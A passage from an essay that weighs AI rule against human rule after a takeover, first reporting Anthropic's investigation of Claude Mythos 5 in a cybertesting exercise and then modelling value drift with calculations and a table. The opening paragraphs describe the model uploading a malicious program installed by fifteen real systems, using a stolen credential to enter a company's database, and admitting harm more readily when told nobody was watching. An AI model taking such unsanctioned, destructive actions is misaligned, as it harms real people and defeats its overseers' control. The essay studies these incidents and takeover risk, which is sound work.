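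Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It tried to get an email address, but signing up required a phone number, so it searched for cryptocurrency to buy one. After that failed, it found a free email service, opened an account on a public software library and uploaded a malicious program. Fifteen real systems installed the program, and Mythos 5 used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing throughout that it was in a simulation.

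Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it was given. When they gave it clearer signs that the targets were real, it admitted more often that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. It also admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

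In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt to hide what had happened and no cooperation between models. It then searched about 481 million other records and found nothing as serious. Other models showed some restraint. A research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, though it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real, but did so much less often when researchers added clues that it had no permission.

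Other tests found similar recklessness. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 had already reported that the model sometimes took destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity showed awareness of breaking rules. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

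Mythos 5 acted like an employee who desperately wants to finish a job and keeps finding excuses for breaking the rules. Because this behaviour is easy to recognise in human terms, it gives some support to Davidson's view that AI systems will care about things humans can understand. It also resembles the drives he feared automated training would produce. If an AI with those drives ruled the world, it might complete enormous numbers of tasks after the people who wanted them were dead.

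But this evidence is limited. Anthropic was assessing its own products, although it has given the research group METR access to the records for an independent investigation. An AI with hidden goals might not reveal them in a security exercise, and none of these models had a chance to seize lasting power. Any model that eventually took over might be much worse than typical ones, for the reasons Davidson gives.

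Newer models may also behave differently. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so nobody knows how well the 30% figure predicts their behaviour in real situations.

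### Whether the AI would keep its values

An AI ruler could drift for many of the same reasons as an uploaded human. It would learn new facts, reconsider its ideas and perhaps modify itself. One participant in the discussion of the Forethought note doubted that any AI that kept learning or improving itself would stay trustworthy for long, and preferred a static AI for positions of power because power could not corrupt it.

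An AI might also preserve its values better than a human could, since the methods for holding values fixed suit a specially designed mind better than Agnes's. This stability would be good if the AI's goals were good, but it would remove any chance of improvement if they were bad. For example, a stable AI that wanted only completed tasks could keep wanting them for a billion years.

Drift does the most harm when a ruler starts with values worth keeping. If an AI's goals were already worthless to people, random changes would usually produce other worthless goals, with some risk that the AI would begin to value suffering. But an AI that had kept some human values could lose them through drift, just as Agnes could. So an AI that is only slightly misaligned might need protection against drift as much as a human ruler would.

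### How drift affects the comparison

A simple calculation shows how much drift could matter. Let 1 be the best possible future by the considered values of people alive today, and 0 be an empty universe. Grace describes the usual argument about AI risk as putting most AI goals near 0. Suppose human rule starts at 0.5, AI rule stays at 0.1, and the rule of a human whose values have drifted completely is also worth 0.1. If 99% of the human advantage survives each century, the gap after *t* centuries is

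0.4 × 0.99^*t*

The gap is 0.36 after ten centuries, 0.2 after 69, about 0.15 after 100 and less than 0.003 after 500. If only 90% of the gap survived each century, it would fall to 0.14 after ten.

On these assumptions, the human ruler never becomes the worse choice. Drift makes the choice less important, but reverses it only if drifted human rule is worse than AI rule. That could happen if drifted people were more likely than AI systems to want others to suffer. Suppose nine out of ten fully drifted rulers produce futures worth 0.1, and the tenth is cruel enough to produce a future worth −1. Their average is −0.01, and AI rule becomes the better choice after about 153 centuries. A misaligned AI could also be cruel, which would lower the value of AI rule and delay the reversal.

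The starting values matter at least as much as the rate of drift. If Davidson's tentative conclusion is right, AI rule might be worth 0.4 and human rule only 0.3. Drift would then lower the value of human rule towards 0.1, widening the gap from 0.1 towards 0.3.

### When the ruler makes the important decisions

The ruler's values matter most when the ruler makes large or permanent decisions. The table shows how much better human rule is than AI rule for different timings of these decisions. It keeps the first set of starting values and the 99% survival rate but varies the worth of fully drifted human rule. A negative number means AI rule is better.

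| When the important decisions are made | Drifted rule worth 0.1 | Drifted rule worth 0 | Drifted rule worth −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Evenly over 100 centuries | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| All after 100 centuries | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Evenly over 1,000 centuries | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| All after 500 centuries | 0.003 | −0.10 | −0.59 |

If the ruler decides everything important at the start, later drift makes no difference. Some major decisions would probably come early, such as whether to kill opponents, who owns the first settlements in space, and whether to make the regime permanent. Others could wait for thousands of years, especially decisions about distant galaxies, which nobody could reach sooner.

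For a fast upload, the table's centuries refer to experienced time rather than calendar time. If Agnes ran at a thousand times human speed, she would have drifted for 100 centuries after ten calendar years, so decisions that seemed early to her subjects could belong in the third row. She could avoid this by running at normal speed until she had made those decisions.

The steady loss of 1% per century is also a guess. Human rule might improve at first, because a takeover tends to select people with unusually bad values, and under the decay model described earlier, extreme people usually become more ordinary with time. Unchecked power could cancel this improvement, and a ruler who froze their values on the first day would prevent it.

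The first row therefore matters most to someone who mainly wants the people alive today to survive. Their main questions are whether the AI would kill everyone and whether the human would, and what the human might want in 10,000 years hardly matters. The lower rows are more relevant to someone who cares most about the distant future and expects rulers to leave most of it undecided for a very long time. In those rows, the answer depends much more on how bad a drifted human ruler could become.
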